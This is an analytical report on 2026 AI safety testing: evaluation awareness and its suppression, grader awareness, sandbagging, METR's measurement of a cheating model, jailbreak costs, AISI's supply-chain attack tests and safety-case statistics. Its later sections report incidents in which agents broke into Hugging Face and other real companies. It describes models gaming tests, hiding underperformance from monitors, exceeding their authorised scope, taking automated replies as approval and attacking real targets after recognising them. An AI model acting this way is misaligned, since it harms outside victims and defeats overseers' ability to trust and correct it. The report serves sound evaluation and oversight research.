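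The follow-up question probably overestimates how often models recognise tests, because a model that has to think hard about whether a conversation was real may reach a conclusion it hadn't reached before. The translation tool sometimes makes things up. The probes underestimate recognition if they miss what the other two methods detect in the realistic scenarios.

To find out whether awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic suppressed it. Researchers took the difference, *v*, between the model's activations on text about a theme such as testing and on matched text without that theme. While the model worked, they subtracted a little of this difference from its activations, *h*, at every layer:

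*h*′ = *h* − 0.01*v*.

They scaled *v* so that a strength of 1 equalled the size of the average activation in the middle of the model. At a strength of 0.01, the model still wrote normally. They did this for three themes (undergoing a test, being monitored, and acting differently when observed) in 200 audit scenarios, weighted towards those where the model often mentioned being tested. As a control, they also subtracted five meaningless differences, such as that between a train arriving and one leaving.

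Only the theme of acting differently when observed had a clear effect on both measures. Stated awareness fell and misaligned behaviour rose. The model was more likely to accept authorisation it couldn't verify, bypass approval steps and cooperate with misuse, and slightly more likely to deceive. Power-seeking and help with weapons of mass destruction stayed rare. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often still noticed the problem while reasoning, but went ahead anyway or didn't mention it in its answer. Anthropic suggests that awareness may matter more for acting on a concern than for noticing it.

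Anthropic calls the increases modest. They suggest that ordinary tests make Mythos 5 look somewhat better behaved than it is, but don't establish by how much. Some of the meaningless differences also changed misaligned behaviour by a similar amount, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the model. On the other hand, the model's stated awareness of being tested fell but didn't disappear, and what remained could still have improved its conduct.

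Anthropic had run the same kind of experiment on the earlier Mythos Preview. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested increased its cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception, and that the model still behaved better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. This is a reassuring sign of progress, but a fairer comparison would suppress awareness in the older models too, since they may also have behaved better because they recognised the tests.

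### Graders in training

The analysis of grader awareness used a different version of Mythos 5, and Anthropic warns that results for the final model could differ significantly. Researchers sampled 50 points from each coding transcript and translated the model's activations at those points. They distinguished nominal awareness, where the model only registers that a grader exists, from exploitative awareness, where it considers how to satisfy the grader. Both were much more common in training tasks that Anthropic had classed as easy to exploit, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only in those tasks.

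Both kinds of awareness increased during training, but nominal awareness increased more. A monitor that read only the chain of thought also found an increase but flagged far fewer cases, so most of this awareness did not appear there.

When the researchers suppressed it, the model less often presented small decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct or said it had followed the user's instructions. Its training reward also fell. These behaviours are mostly habits of style, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misbehaviour. But if a grader rewards claims of obedience, a model will learn to make them, and evaluators who rely on the model's final report in a safety test could mistake those claims for obedience.

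Grader awareness was low in transcripts of real use inside Anthropic. When the researchers rewrote training tasks to look more like real use, the habits and the reward both declined, but grader awareness fell only modestly. Other features of the training tasks must therefore contribute to the habits. Anthropic sees no cause for concern about the model's alignment, but accepts that too much grader awareness could affect how behaviour carries over from training to use.

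Anthropic remains "fairly confident" that it can test Mythos 5 for major alignment problems, because it has realistic internal data for some of the scenarios that worry it most and because earlier Claude models behaved in use roughly as their tests had predicted. The second argument is stronger because it compares tests with what actually happened. But it depends on Anthropic noticing misbehaviour in use, and it is weakest for rare, high-stakes situations that haven't come up yet.

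### What the newest cards report

In OpenAI's simulation of past coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI kept only the tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks.

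Stated awareness therefore can't explain Astra's advantage. Unstated awareness could in principle, but if Astra would otherwise misbehave as often as Sol, it would have to recognise the test and behave well in at least 53% of the cases where it would have been flagged. That is a high share, given that another model picked Astra's simulated ending as the real one 42.6% of the time in these tasks.

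Apollo's tests were less lifelike, or at least Astra treated them that way. Astra's stated awareness of being tested was 41.1% at the second-highest reasoning setting, where GPT-5.5, the only comparison available, was at 27.7%. At the highest setting, Astra's figure rose to 50.6%. In Apollo's research task, Astra falsified labels in 0.17% of runs and Sol in 36%. Awareness could explain the whole difference only if Astra recognised the test in about 99.5% of runs. That is possible, though it sounds far-fetched, because all 10,000 runs used one scenario, and a model that recognises the scenario once may well recognise it nearly every time. Thousands of repetitions therefore add little protection against this confound.

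Rates from different test rounds are hard to compare. Forkast reports that an earlier Apollo evaluation found rates of stated awareness of being tested of 43% for a GPT-5.5 snapshot and 16% for Sol. The GPT-5.5 figure is well above the 27.7% in the Astra card. The Sol figure is hard to interpret because, according to OpenAI, Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought when comparing it with Astra.

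OpenAI also looks for what it calls oversight gaming, in which reasoning about graders or monitors appears to lead to the good behaviour under test. A model judges this from the chain of thought, which OpenAI concedes can't establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour. On the planted-string hacking test, Astra speculated a lot, but mostly about whether its task was deliberately impossible. Sol also reasoned about how OpenAI had built the trap. This is mild evidence that Astra's perfect score didn't come from spotting the trap, though it covers only the reasoning Astra wrote down.

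Test awareness has mostly risen in recent models. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and he expects future versions to be aware all the time unless OpenAI changes course. Anthropic found significantly more stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in prior models. It also found more in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7, although thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that one set of audit data pointed the other way. For Mythos 5, Anthropic saw no dramatic jump but considered the level significant. OpenAI proposes treating tests with a lot of metagaming like tests whose questions the model saw in training. That would mean discounting half of Apollo's results for Astra at the highest setting.

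### Sandbagging and missing capabilities

A model that scores high on a test of dangerous skills without cheating has those skills, but a model that scores low may also have them and not have used them. Developers rely on low scores when they judge that a model is below a danger threshold and doesn't need the strongest safeguards. A model that recognises such a test could avoid those safeguards by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly.

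Anthropic checked 2,440 transcripts of capability tests on Mythos 5 for signs of refusal, deliberate error or low effort: 240 on AI research, 500 on cybersecurity and 1,700 on biology. The biology tests used the helpful-only version of the model. Another Claude model scored each transcript, and a researcher read the nine with raised scores. In six, the model considered refusing but did the task. In two, it decided not to try very hard at the most harmful part of a biology task. In the last, it declined to game a benchmark.

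Anthropic concluded that the final model showed no concerning sandbagging and that the helpful-only version's hesitation probably had little effect on the results. That seems reasonable for open hesitation, but the method is much weaker against a model that holds back without leaving a trace in the transcript. The grader also came from the same model family. OpenAI reports that Astra could underperform on tests undetected when instructed to. That ability makes a clean transcript less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Astra would choose to underperform without being told to.

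A model can also score below its actual capability without intending to. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task unnoticed, Mythos 5 almost never succeeded with the standard instructions when the monitor could read its reasoning. After Anthropic automatically tuned the instructions, its success rate rose to 9.2%.

An unexpected drop in a measured dangerous capability can therefore have several causes. GPT-6.2 scored slightly lower than the previous generation on some biology tests, and thezvi worries that it may have recognised the tests or sandbagged. Noise or stricter refusals could also explain the drop. To tell these causes apart, a developer could train a copy of the model on similar tasks and see whether it gains the missing skill unusually fast.

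### Cheating and capability scores

Misconduct can also make a model look more capable than it is. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. It fits a curve to the results, roughly

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>β</sup>),

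where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

Sol cheated more often, as far as METR could detect, than any public model it had tested in the same agent software. In one task it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

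| Runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR normally uses the first row, which would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. That figure may be too low, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that determine where the curve crosses 50%. Counting them as successes measures Sol's ability to pass by any means. The tasks also take people a day at most, so a horizon of 270 hours is far beyond the data. METR considered none of the figures robust, and judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of other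 leading models.

The effect is often much smaller. When Anthropic found three more unintended solutions in Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a web-research test, the score fell only from 83.97% to 83.73%. The size of the effect depends on how many runs involve cheating and how much those runs count towards the score.

Cheating also distorts measurements of how much a safety measure reduces capability. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the rest. Its developer then trains it not to cheat, and it solves 5 of those 20 honestly. The score falls from 80 to 65 if the tester counts cheating as success, but rises from 60 to 65 if the tester counts it as failure. A developer that counts undetected cheating as success will therefore see the less honest model as more capable, and may be reluctant to fix it.

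METR was partly reassured by how overt Sol's misconduct was, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. About ten weeks later, Astra showed far fewer faults and a less revealing chain of thought. Either better alignment or better concealment would produce that record. Astra's large improvement on visible actions favours better alignment, but according to METR, ordinary testing before release can't rule out better concealment.

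### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides an open tool that measures how well models spot tests and how easily each benchmark can be recognised as one. Developers could publish the benchmark's recognisability beside every safety score. Anthropic's experience suggests that building scenarios from real sessions makes tests much harder to recognise, but not indistinguishable from real use.

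There may also be a limit to how realistic tests can be. A test in which an agent finds instructions for escaping its sandbox looks suspicious however well the tester builds it. The test would still be representative if a real case also looked suspicious to the model, as it might. Anthropic can't tell yet whether real cases do look suspicious, because it has no comparable supply of real high-stakes transcripts.

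Data from real use avoids the problem of artificial scenarios, and a developer can collect it from employees or a small group of customers before a wide release. But someone still has to notice the misbehaviour, and a model that hides it from monitors will look good in this data too. Real use also contains few of the rare situations that matter most for a strict safety limit. The data is more useful for studying everyday overstepping, where a developer can check whether its tests predicted the rate.

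Tests on internal activity are the only remedy here that can detect when a model recognises a test without saying so, but they are immature. Heidari and colleagues found that what a model represents, what it says and how it responds to suppression can disagree, so an encouraging result on one doesn't carry over to the others. The tests also require access to the model's parameters, which outside evaluators rarely get. They will stop working if developers train models to score well on them. Anthropic says it never used its probes as a direct training signal, but it sometimes fixed training problems the probes revealed, which over many generations could favour models whose problems the probes miss.

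## Attack tests by outsiders and how low a failure rate they can establish

A developer that attacks its own model chooses the attacks and decides when to stop. Outside attackers have less reason to hold back. Their tests in 2026 found large differences between companies and contradicted one of OpenAI's main claims about GPT-6 Astra. But even if thousands of attacks fail, the model could still fail often enough to matter in a product with millions of users.

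### What it costs to break a model

In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each. FAR.AI defines this as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports these costs:

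| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every domain tested, $24 for cybersecurity alone |

Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable public model at the time and Sol was OpenAI's flagship. This is good evidence that a model can be near the top on both capability and safeguards. The safeguards still had drawbacks, as Fable's interrupted Terminal-Bench trials showed.

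FAR.AI combined known attack components, many of them public, into roughly 1,500 attacks, according to The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* The $14,000 is a lower bound that depends on how much FAR.AI tested. If ten times as many attacks had failed, it would presumably be about ten times higher, although the models would be no safer.

The estimates also assume a low-effort attacker. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's refusals. It also found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. A cost of $14,000 wouldn't deter a government or an organised criminal group, especially as a universal jailbreak keeps working until the developer blocks it.

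Skilled attackers had broken well-defended models before. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team had found universal jailbreaks in every frontier model it tested, although the work had become much harder. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. In spring 2026, AISI's testers got past GPT-5.5's safeguards in about six hours, according to Digital Today. AISI had also announced an automated method in February that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. That FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Fable or Sol is therefore a real achievement for their developers, but fairly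 weak evidence that none exists.

The largest test of this kind was a public competition that Gray Swan and AISI held in 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models and broke every model at least once. Each model faced about 82,000 attacks on average, so even a model that failed on only one attack in 10,000 would have had a 99.97% chance of breaking at least once.

The best models have become much harder to break since then. Far fewer of Gray Swan's prompt injections succeed against Astra than against Sol, and Gemini 4 Argon's result on the public tracker implies that about 0.16% of attempts succeed. At that rate, about 130 of 82,000 attacks of similar strength would succeed against Argon. A repeat of the 2025 competition with the best current models would therefore probably produce the same headline result, even though each attack would be far less likely to work.

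### Why two tests of Astra disagree

OpenAI says that Astra is better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". In OpenAI's planted-string test, Sol attacked the off-limits target in more than half of runs and Astra never did. In a test AISI published on 28 September 2026, Astra did worse than Sol. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues placed OpenAI's models in simulated hacking exercises and counted how often they attacked outsiders. Astra tried to get malicious code into an outside open-source project in 29% of runs, Sol in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the first two figures as 29.2% and 6.3%.

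AISI used a language model to write 100 scenarios, drawing on recent incidents, including one in AISI's own testing. In most of them, the tested model started partway through a difficult exercise, with apparently accidental internet access and a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the tools, websites and people that the tested model dealt with. AISI ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, and found no sign that its prompts encouraged the attacks. Some runs ended before the model got past an early stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

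The 60 of 499 runs (12%) in OpenAI's system card probably come from an earlier round of the same evaluation. Both sets of results fit a design with 100 scenarios and five runs of each, and Souly and colleagues made the simulation more realistic after early testing. Other results changed too. In the scenarios most likely to cause trouble, Astra took an automated reply as permission in 27% of runs in the card and 44% in the later report. The two accounts may also differ in what they count as an attack.

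AISI's results for Astra with clearer instructions also seem to conflict. The card reports attacks in 2 of 500 runs, and the later report in 4 of 49, but those 49 runs cover only the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often during early testing. If the other 90 scenarios had produced no attacks, the later rate would be about 4 in 500, or 0.8%, close to the card's 0.4%.

Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between Astra and Sol. Assuming AISI tested both models on all 100 scenarios, the 23-point difference would have a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 33 points even if five runs of a scenario gave no more information than one. The ten troublesome scenarios don't explain the gap either, because they account for at most 26 of Astra's roughly 146 completed attacks. Without them, its rate would still be about 27%.

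The tasks differed much more than the configurations, so they are a better explanation for the conflict with OpenAI's test. Both organisations switched off the production safeguards against hacking and ran the models at maximum reasoning effort. They may have used slightly different snapshots of Astra, but that is unlikely to reverse the ranking.

In OpenAI's test, the shortcut is to steal the answer, a kind of cheating that OpenAI's training penalised. In AISI's test, the model attacks a third party as a step towards solving its assigned problem. A model could learn not to steal answers and still treat such an attack as a legitimate way to finish its work. Astra's reasoning fits this explanation. It justified attacks on the grounds that nobody had explicitly forbidden them, that Astra had designed them to be harmless, or that Astra had no other route left.

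Vague instructions contributed to the attacks but don't fully explain them. When AISI added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, attacks in the ten troublesome scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. But OpenAI's test doesn't explicitly forbid the shortcut either, and Astra didn't take it. In AISI's test, Astra sometimes attacked even after concluding that the target was out of scope.

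The absence of a human supervisor may matter more. Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs in the ten scenarios, whereas Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. AISI's software answered every question with the same automated message to proceed using its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval even after noting that no human had written it. Asking is an improvement on Sol's behaviour, but it isn't a safeguard if the model treats the lack of a human answer as approval, and agents often work when nobody is available to answer.

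Souly and colleagues think that recognising the simulation also contributed to some of Astra's attacks, but they still find the behaviour concerning. Astra sometimes spotted real errors in the simulation, but at other times it described the people it was deceiving as real. Awareness of being tested could in theory explain both results, if Astra avoided OpenAI's planted string because it suspected a trap and attacked AISI's outsiders because it thought they didn't exist. In OpenAI's analysis of its reasoning, however, Astra seldom seemed to suspect the trap, which makes the first half of that explanation less likely.

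Finally, AISI's figures combine willingness with skill:

completed attacks = share of runs in which the model tries × share of tries that reach the last stage.

If both models tried in 40% of runs, but Astra reached the last stage in 73% of its tries and Sol in 16%, they would reach it in about 29% and 6% of all runs. AISI found more unsanctioned behaviour from Astra overall, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The explanation hardly matters to a victim, because a model that is better at completing attacks is more dangerous even if it is no more willing to try.

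OpenAI's claim therefore holds for the restrictions it tested but is too broad as a general statement about scope. On AISI's measure, the rate rose with each of the three models, so safety got worse instead of keeping pace. OpenAI published AISI's early findings in its system card, but without a figure for Sol, which would have revealed the reversal. Gooding points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left the findings out. AISI thinks OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, so these rates don't describe the public product, but they do show how much it depends on those safeguards.

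### How many clean tests a strict limit needs

Suppose a model passes every test. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 300 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%, and a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million clean tests. If one test fails, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the tester needs 4.7 million tests to support the same limit.

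This affects how to read some of the zeros in the system cards. OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks produced no flags at severity 4, the level for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. Even if the monitor missed nothing, the true rate could be as high as 55 such cases per million tasks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak among its 1,500 attacks. Even if it had drawn them at random, as many as one in 500 attacks of that kind could still be universal.

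What a given failure rate means in practice depends on how much people use the model. The chance of at least one failure in *N* independent uses is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

The table applies this formula to the highest failure rate that each number of clean tests leaves open.

| Clean tests | Failure rate still possible | Chance of a failure in 1,000 uses | Chance of a failure in 1 million uses |
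|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% |

To keep the chance of any failure in *N* uses below about 5%, the failure rate *p* has to be below 0.05/*N*. Since *n* tests without a failure only establish that *p* is below 3/*n*, the developer needs 3/*n* to be below 0.05/*N*, or about 60 tests for every future use. No company can test a popular product 60 times as much as its customers will use it. If "strictly safe" means that a given kind of failure will probably never happen, testing alone can't establish that a widely used model is strictly safe.

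By the same formula, a large improvement per attempt may help little against a persistent attacker. OpenAI reports that on its own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of attacks and Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 of them would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and would be practically certain to succeed against Sol.

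Long tasks are expensive to test in such numbers. In December, AISI had OpenAI's models, with their safeguards disabled, try to break into a hardened simulated company network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Three million runs at that price would cost about $500 million.

Grading errors also become a problem, because a grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would report about 3,000 failures in 3 million tests even if the model never failed. Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 using 7,826 different harmful requests. To limit false alarms, the study counted a jailbreak only if at least two of three judge models confirmed it. If each judge wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000, independently of the others, at least two would wrongly flag the same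 answer only about three times in a million. But the judges may make the same mistakes, and then adding more of them helps much less.

### Attackers who adapt

The 3/*n* rule requires independent tests that resemble future use, and repeating one scenario doesn't provide them. In addition to its main tests, Apollo Research ran Astra 20,000 times on a research task with prompts that explained how false data labels would cause harm, and Astra never falsified a label. The rule gives an upper limit of 0.015% on the failure rate, but only for that task with that explanation.

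When a test has several scenarios with *m* runs each, a common approximation for the effective number of tests is

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If *r* were 0.5 in AISI's evaluation, 500 runs would be worth about 167 independent ones. A tester can reduce this loss by running more scenarios fewer times.

Intelligent attackers pose a deeper problem because they look for weak points instead of sampling requests at random. Suppose one in 10,000 possible attacks gets past a safeguard. A tester who tries 3,000 at random has a 74% chance of finding nothing, and could then correctly report with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of attacks work. But an attacker who tries 30,000 has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it. If it is a universal jailbreak, the attacker's success rate rises from 0.01%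 to more than 75%.

Real attackers can do better than this because they learn from each refusal instead of searching at random. They also share what they find, so one discovery can cause thousands of failures in a day. The average failure rate before the discovery is almost useless for predicting the rate after it. OpenAI's tests with adaptive attackers are more informative here than its fixed set of prompts, but they cover only the attackers OpenAI built.

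Developers can also adapt, by banning accounts that send thousands of suspicious requests and blocking jailbreaks once they know about them. If bans stop most attackers after 100 attempts, a weakness that takes 30,000 attempts to find matters much less, unless the attacker can practise on a similar system elsewhere. For deliberate misuse, it is therefore more useful to express a safety limit as the money, time or skill that an attack requires, as FAR.AI and AISI do, than as a failure rate. A strict limit might be that an expert team with a month and $1 million should find no universal jailbreak. Outsiders could test that directly, although one team's failure would not show that other such teams would also fail.

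### Forecasting failures that are too rare to observe

A tester with enough access to a language model can calculate how likely it is to produce a particular harmful answer, even if it never does so during the test, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. This distinguishes a prompt that leads to that answer once in a thousand tries from one that does so once in a billion. An ordinary pass-or-fail test would probably record both as passes.

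The tester can then see how the highest chance of a harmful answer rises with the number of prompts. Suppose the most dangerous of 1,000 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, the most dangerous of 10,000 has a chance of one in 100,000, and the most dangerous of 100,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The tester can forecast from these 100,000 prompts that the most dangerous of 100 million will have a chance of about one in ten, provided that the pattern continues and the future prompts come from the same mix as the tested ones. An attacker will try to break the second assumption, so such forecasts are more useful for accidents in ordinary use than for attacks.

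Testers can also concentrate on rare situations and then account for how rare they are:

overall failure rate = frequency of the situation × failure rate in that situation.

If one agent task in 100,000 resembled AISI's scenarios and Astra attacked an outsider in 29% of those, it would make about three attacks per million tasks, which would break a limit of one in a million. A random sample would need about a million tasks to have a 95% chance of catching at least one attack, whereas AISI found more than a hundred in about 500 runs with its method. The frequency is the weak part of this calculation because 1 in 100,000 is an invented figure, and the developer would have to estimate the real one from usage data. Astra would also have to behave the same way in simulation as in real use, which is doubtful.

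This approach finds failures that somebody has thought to look for. AISI built its scenarios from past incidents. It concedes that a full assessment also requires spotting failures that earlier models never showed, which it calls an open technical question.

### Safety cases

Since no single test can support a strict limit, developers need a way to combine different kinds of evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It states the claim, breaks it into premises, and gives the evidence for each. Critics can then see which premises the conclusion depends on, which they can't see from a list of test results.

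The simplest safety case is that a model can't do serious harm even if it tries. In November 2024, AISI published a template for making this "inability" argument about hacking. OpenAI can't make it for Astra, because it says the model has reached the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. As models become more capable, developers can no longer use the argument that is easiest to check and have to rely on the model's disposition and the strength of its safeguards.

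The argument OpenAI put forward in September 2026 for releasing Astra to the public can be set out as a safety case with four premises:

| Premise | OpenAI's main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Astra rarely takes harmful actions of its own accord | No attacks on the planted string, half as many serious flags as Sol | Attacks on outsiders in AISI's simulations |
| Refusals and classifiers stop malicious users | Better resistance to jailbreaks than earlier models | Attackers can adapt and share what works |
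| Monitoring catches harmful actions that get through | A monitor that reads both reasoning and actions | It can act too late, and Astra's reasoning reveals less |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Astra behaves better than Sol | No numerical limit |

The assumption that monitoring will catch misconduct is weakest when the misconduct is quiet. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to hide deliberate underperformance, monitors that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of cases on one benchmark and none on another, according to Gooding. One component of the production monitoring system caught 2.1% of cases on the second benchmark when Astra had the strongest instructions to evade it. Destructive actions are easier to catch, but monitors may catch them too late to prevent the damage.

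The premise about acceptable risk is even harder to defend, because a model could be much better than Sol and still be too dangerous to release. Sol's agents had taken part in a real attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI would need to say how many serious failures it would accept, and over how many uses, before anyone could judge whether the evidence is strong enough.

The argument also depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose refusal training misses 8.5% of attacks, a classifier misses 1% and a monitor misses 10%. If the layers fail independently, about 0.0085% of attacks get past all three. But if every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the other two, 1% get through, more than 100 times as many. A developer can check this by attacking the complete system, rather than testing each layer separately and multiplying the results.

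A safety case also has to change as new evidence arrives, even if the model stays the same. In September, Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in tests by the security lab Irregular. In December, Astra broke into AISI's hardened network in every run it completed, while Sol failed every time, Help Net Security reports. AISI's network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the result doesn't mean that Astra can break into any well-defended company. But a safety case based on Irregular's result would still have needed revising within three months of Astra's release.

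## Incidents during testing and use

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Such incidents are like case reports in medicine. One patient's severe reaction refutes the claim that a drug never causes it, but doesn't show how common the reaction is. For that, a doctor needs to know how many people took the drug and how many reactions went unreported. The same applies to a model:

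expected number of known incidents = *N* × *p* × *d*,

where *N* is the number of uses, *p* is the chance that a use leads to an incident, and *d* is the chance that someone notices the incident and makes it public. Incident reports usually give only the left-hand side. But they can explain how a failure came about, which a test score can't.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It had cut the agents off from the internet. To measure their full ability, it had also switched off the safeguards in its products, such as classifiers and a second model that reviews risky actions. The agents got online through a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into production systems at Hugging Face,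 which hosts AI models and datasets, and took credentials, private code and some private data. OpenAI attributes most of the attack to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. It had trained the internal model to be highly persistent and never meant to release it. Some Sol agents also took part.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, shared an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Agents took part even after recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, although at least one refused because it considered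 it malicious.

The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the strings that counted as correct answers. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had got the answers, so they set out to learn how it worked and how to fool it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check. Instead of deterring the agents, this belief led them to try to defeat the check. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which fits METR's account.

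Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about the company's own systems on 19 July, and the next day the two companies discovered they were tracing the same credentials. Agents in training had already used the package service in May to leave one another messages and get online. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. It fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents were online again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these earlier events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

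OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out on 9 July, while this was going on. It rated Sol "High" in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, and called the launch safeguards OpenAI's most robust yet. The product's safeguards may well have been that robust, but the most dangerous system OpenAI was running that week was a different model with those safeguards turned off.

The difficulty of the tasks had a lot to do with the agents' behaviour. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of them are probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700:

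(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and a way for them to influence one another. Its scale was probably unusual, but the tendency behind it was less so. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model, it found that the agents had probed off-limits infrastructure more and more as training went on, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, gained access to it, copied it and got full credit. OpenAI wants persistent models because they are better at long, complex tasks, but it found that persistence can also amplify misalignment, as it did in this case.

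### Internet access by mistake and by design

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, across six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude entered the systems of three real organisations. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm whose test environment Anthropic was using. The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring it uses in its products.

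The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Claude then used credentials stolen from one of them, which belonged to a security company, to get further into that company's infrastructure. It had reasoned early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the calendar said 2026.
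- A newer internal model broke into a third company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found them. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything. On 24 July, the day it identified the incidents, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5, in which it repeated its judgement that Fable 5, which has the same parameters as Mythos 5, posed "very low alignment risk".

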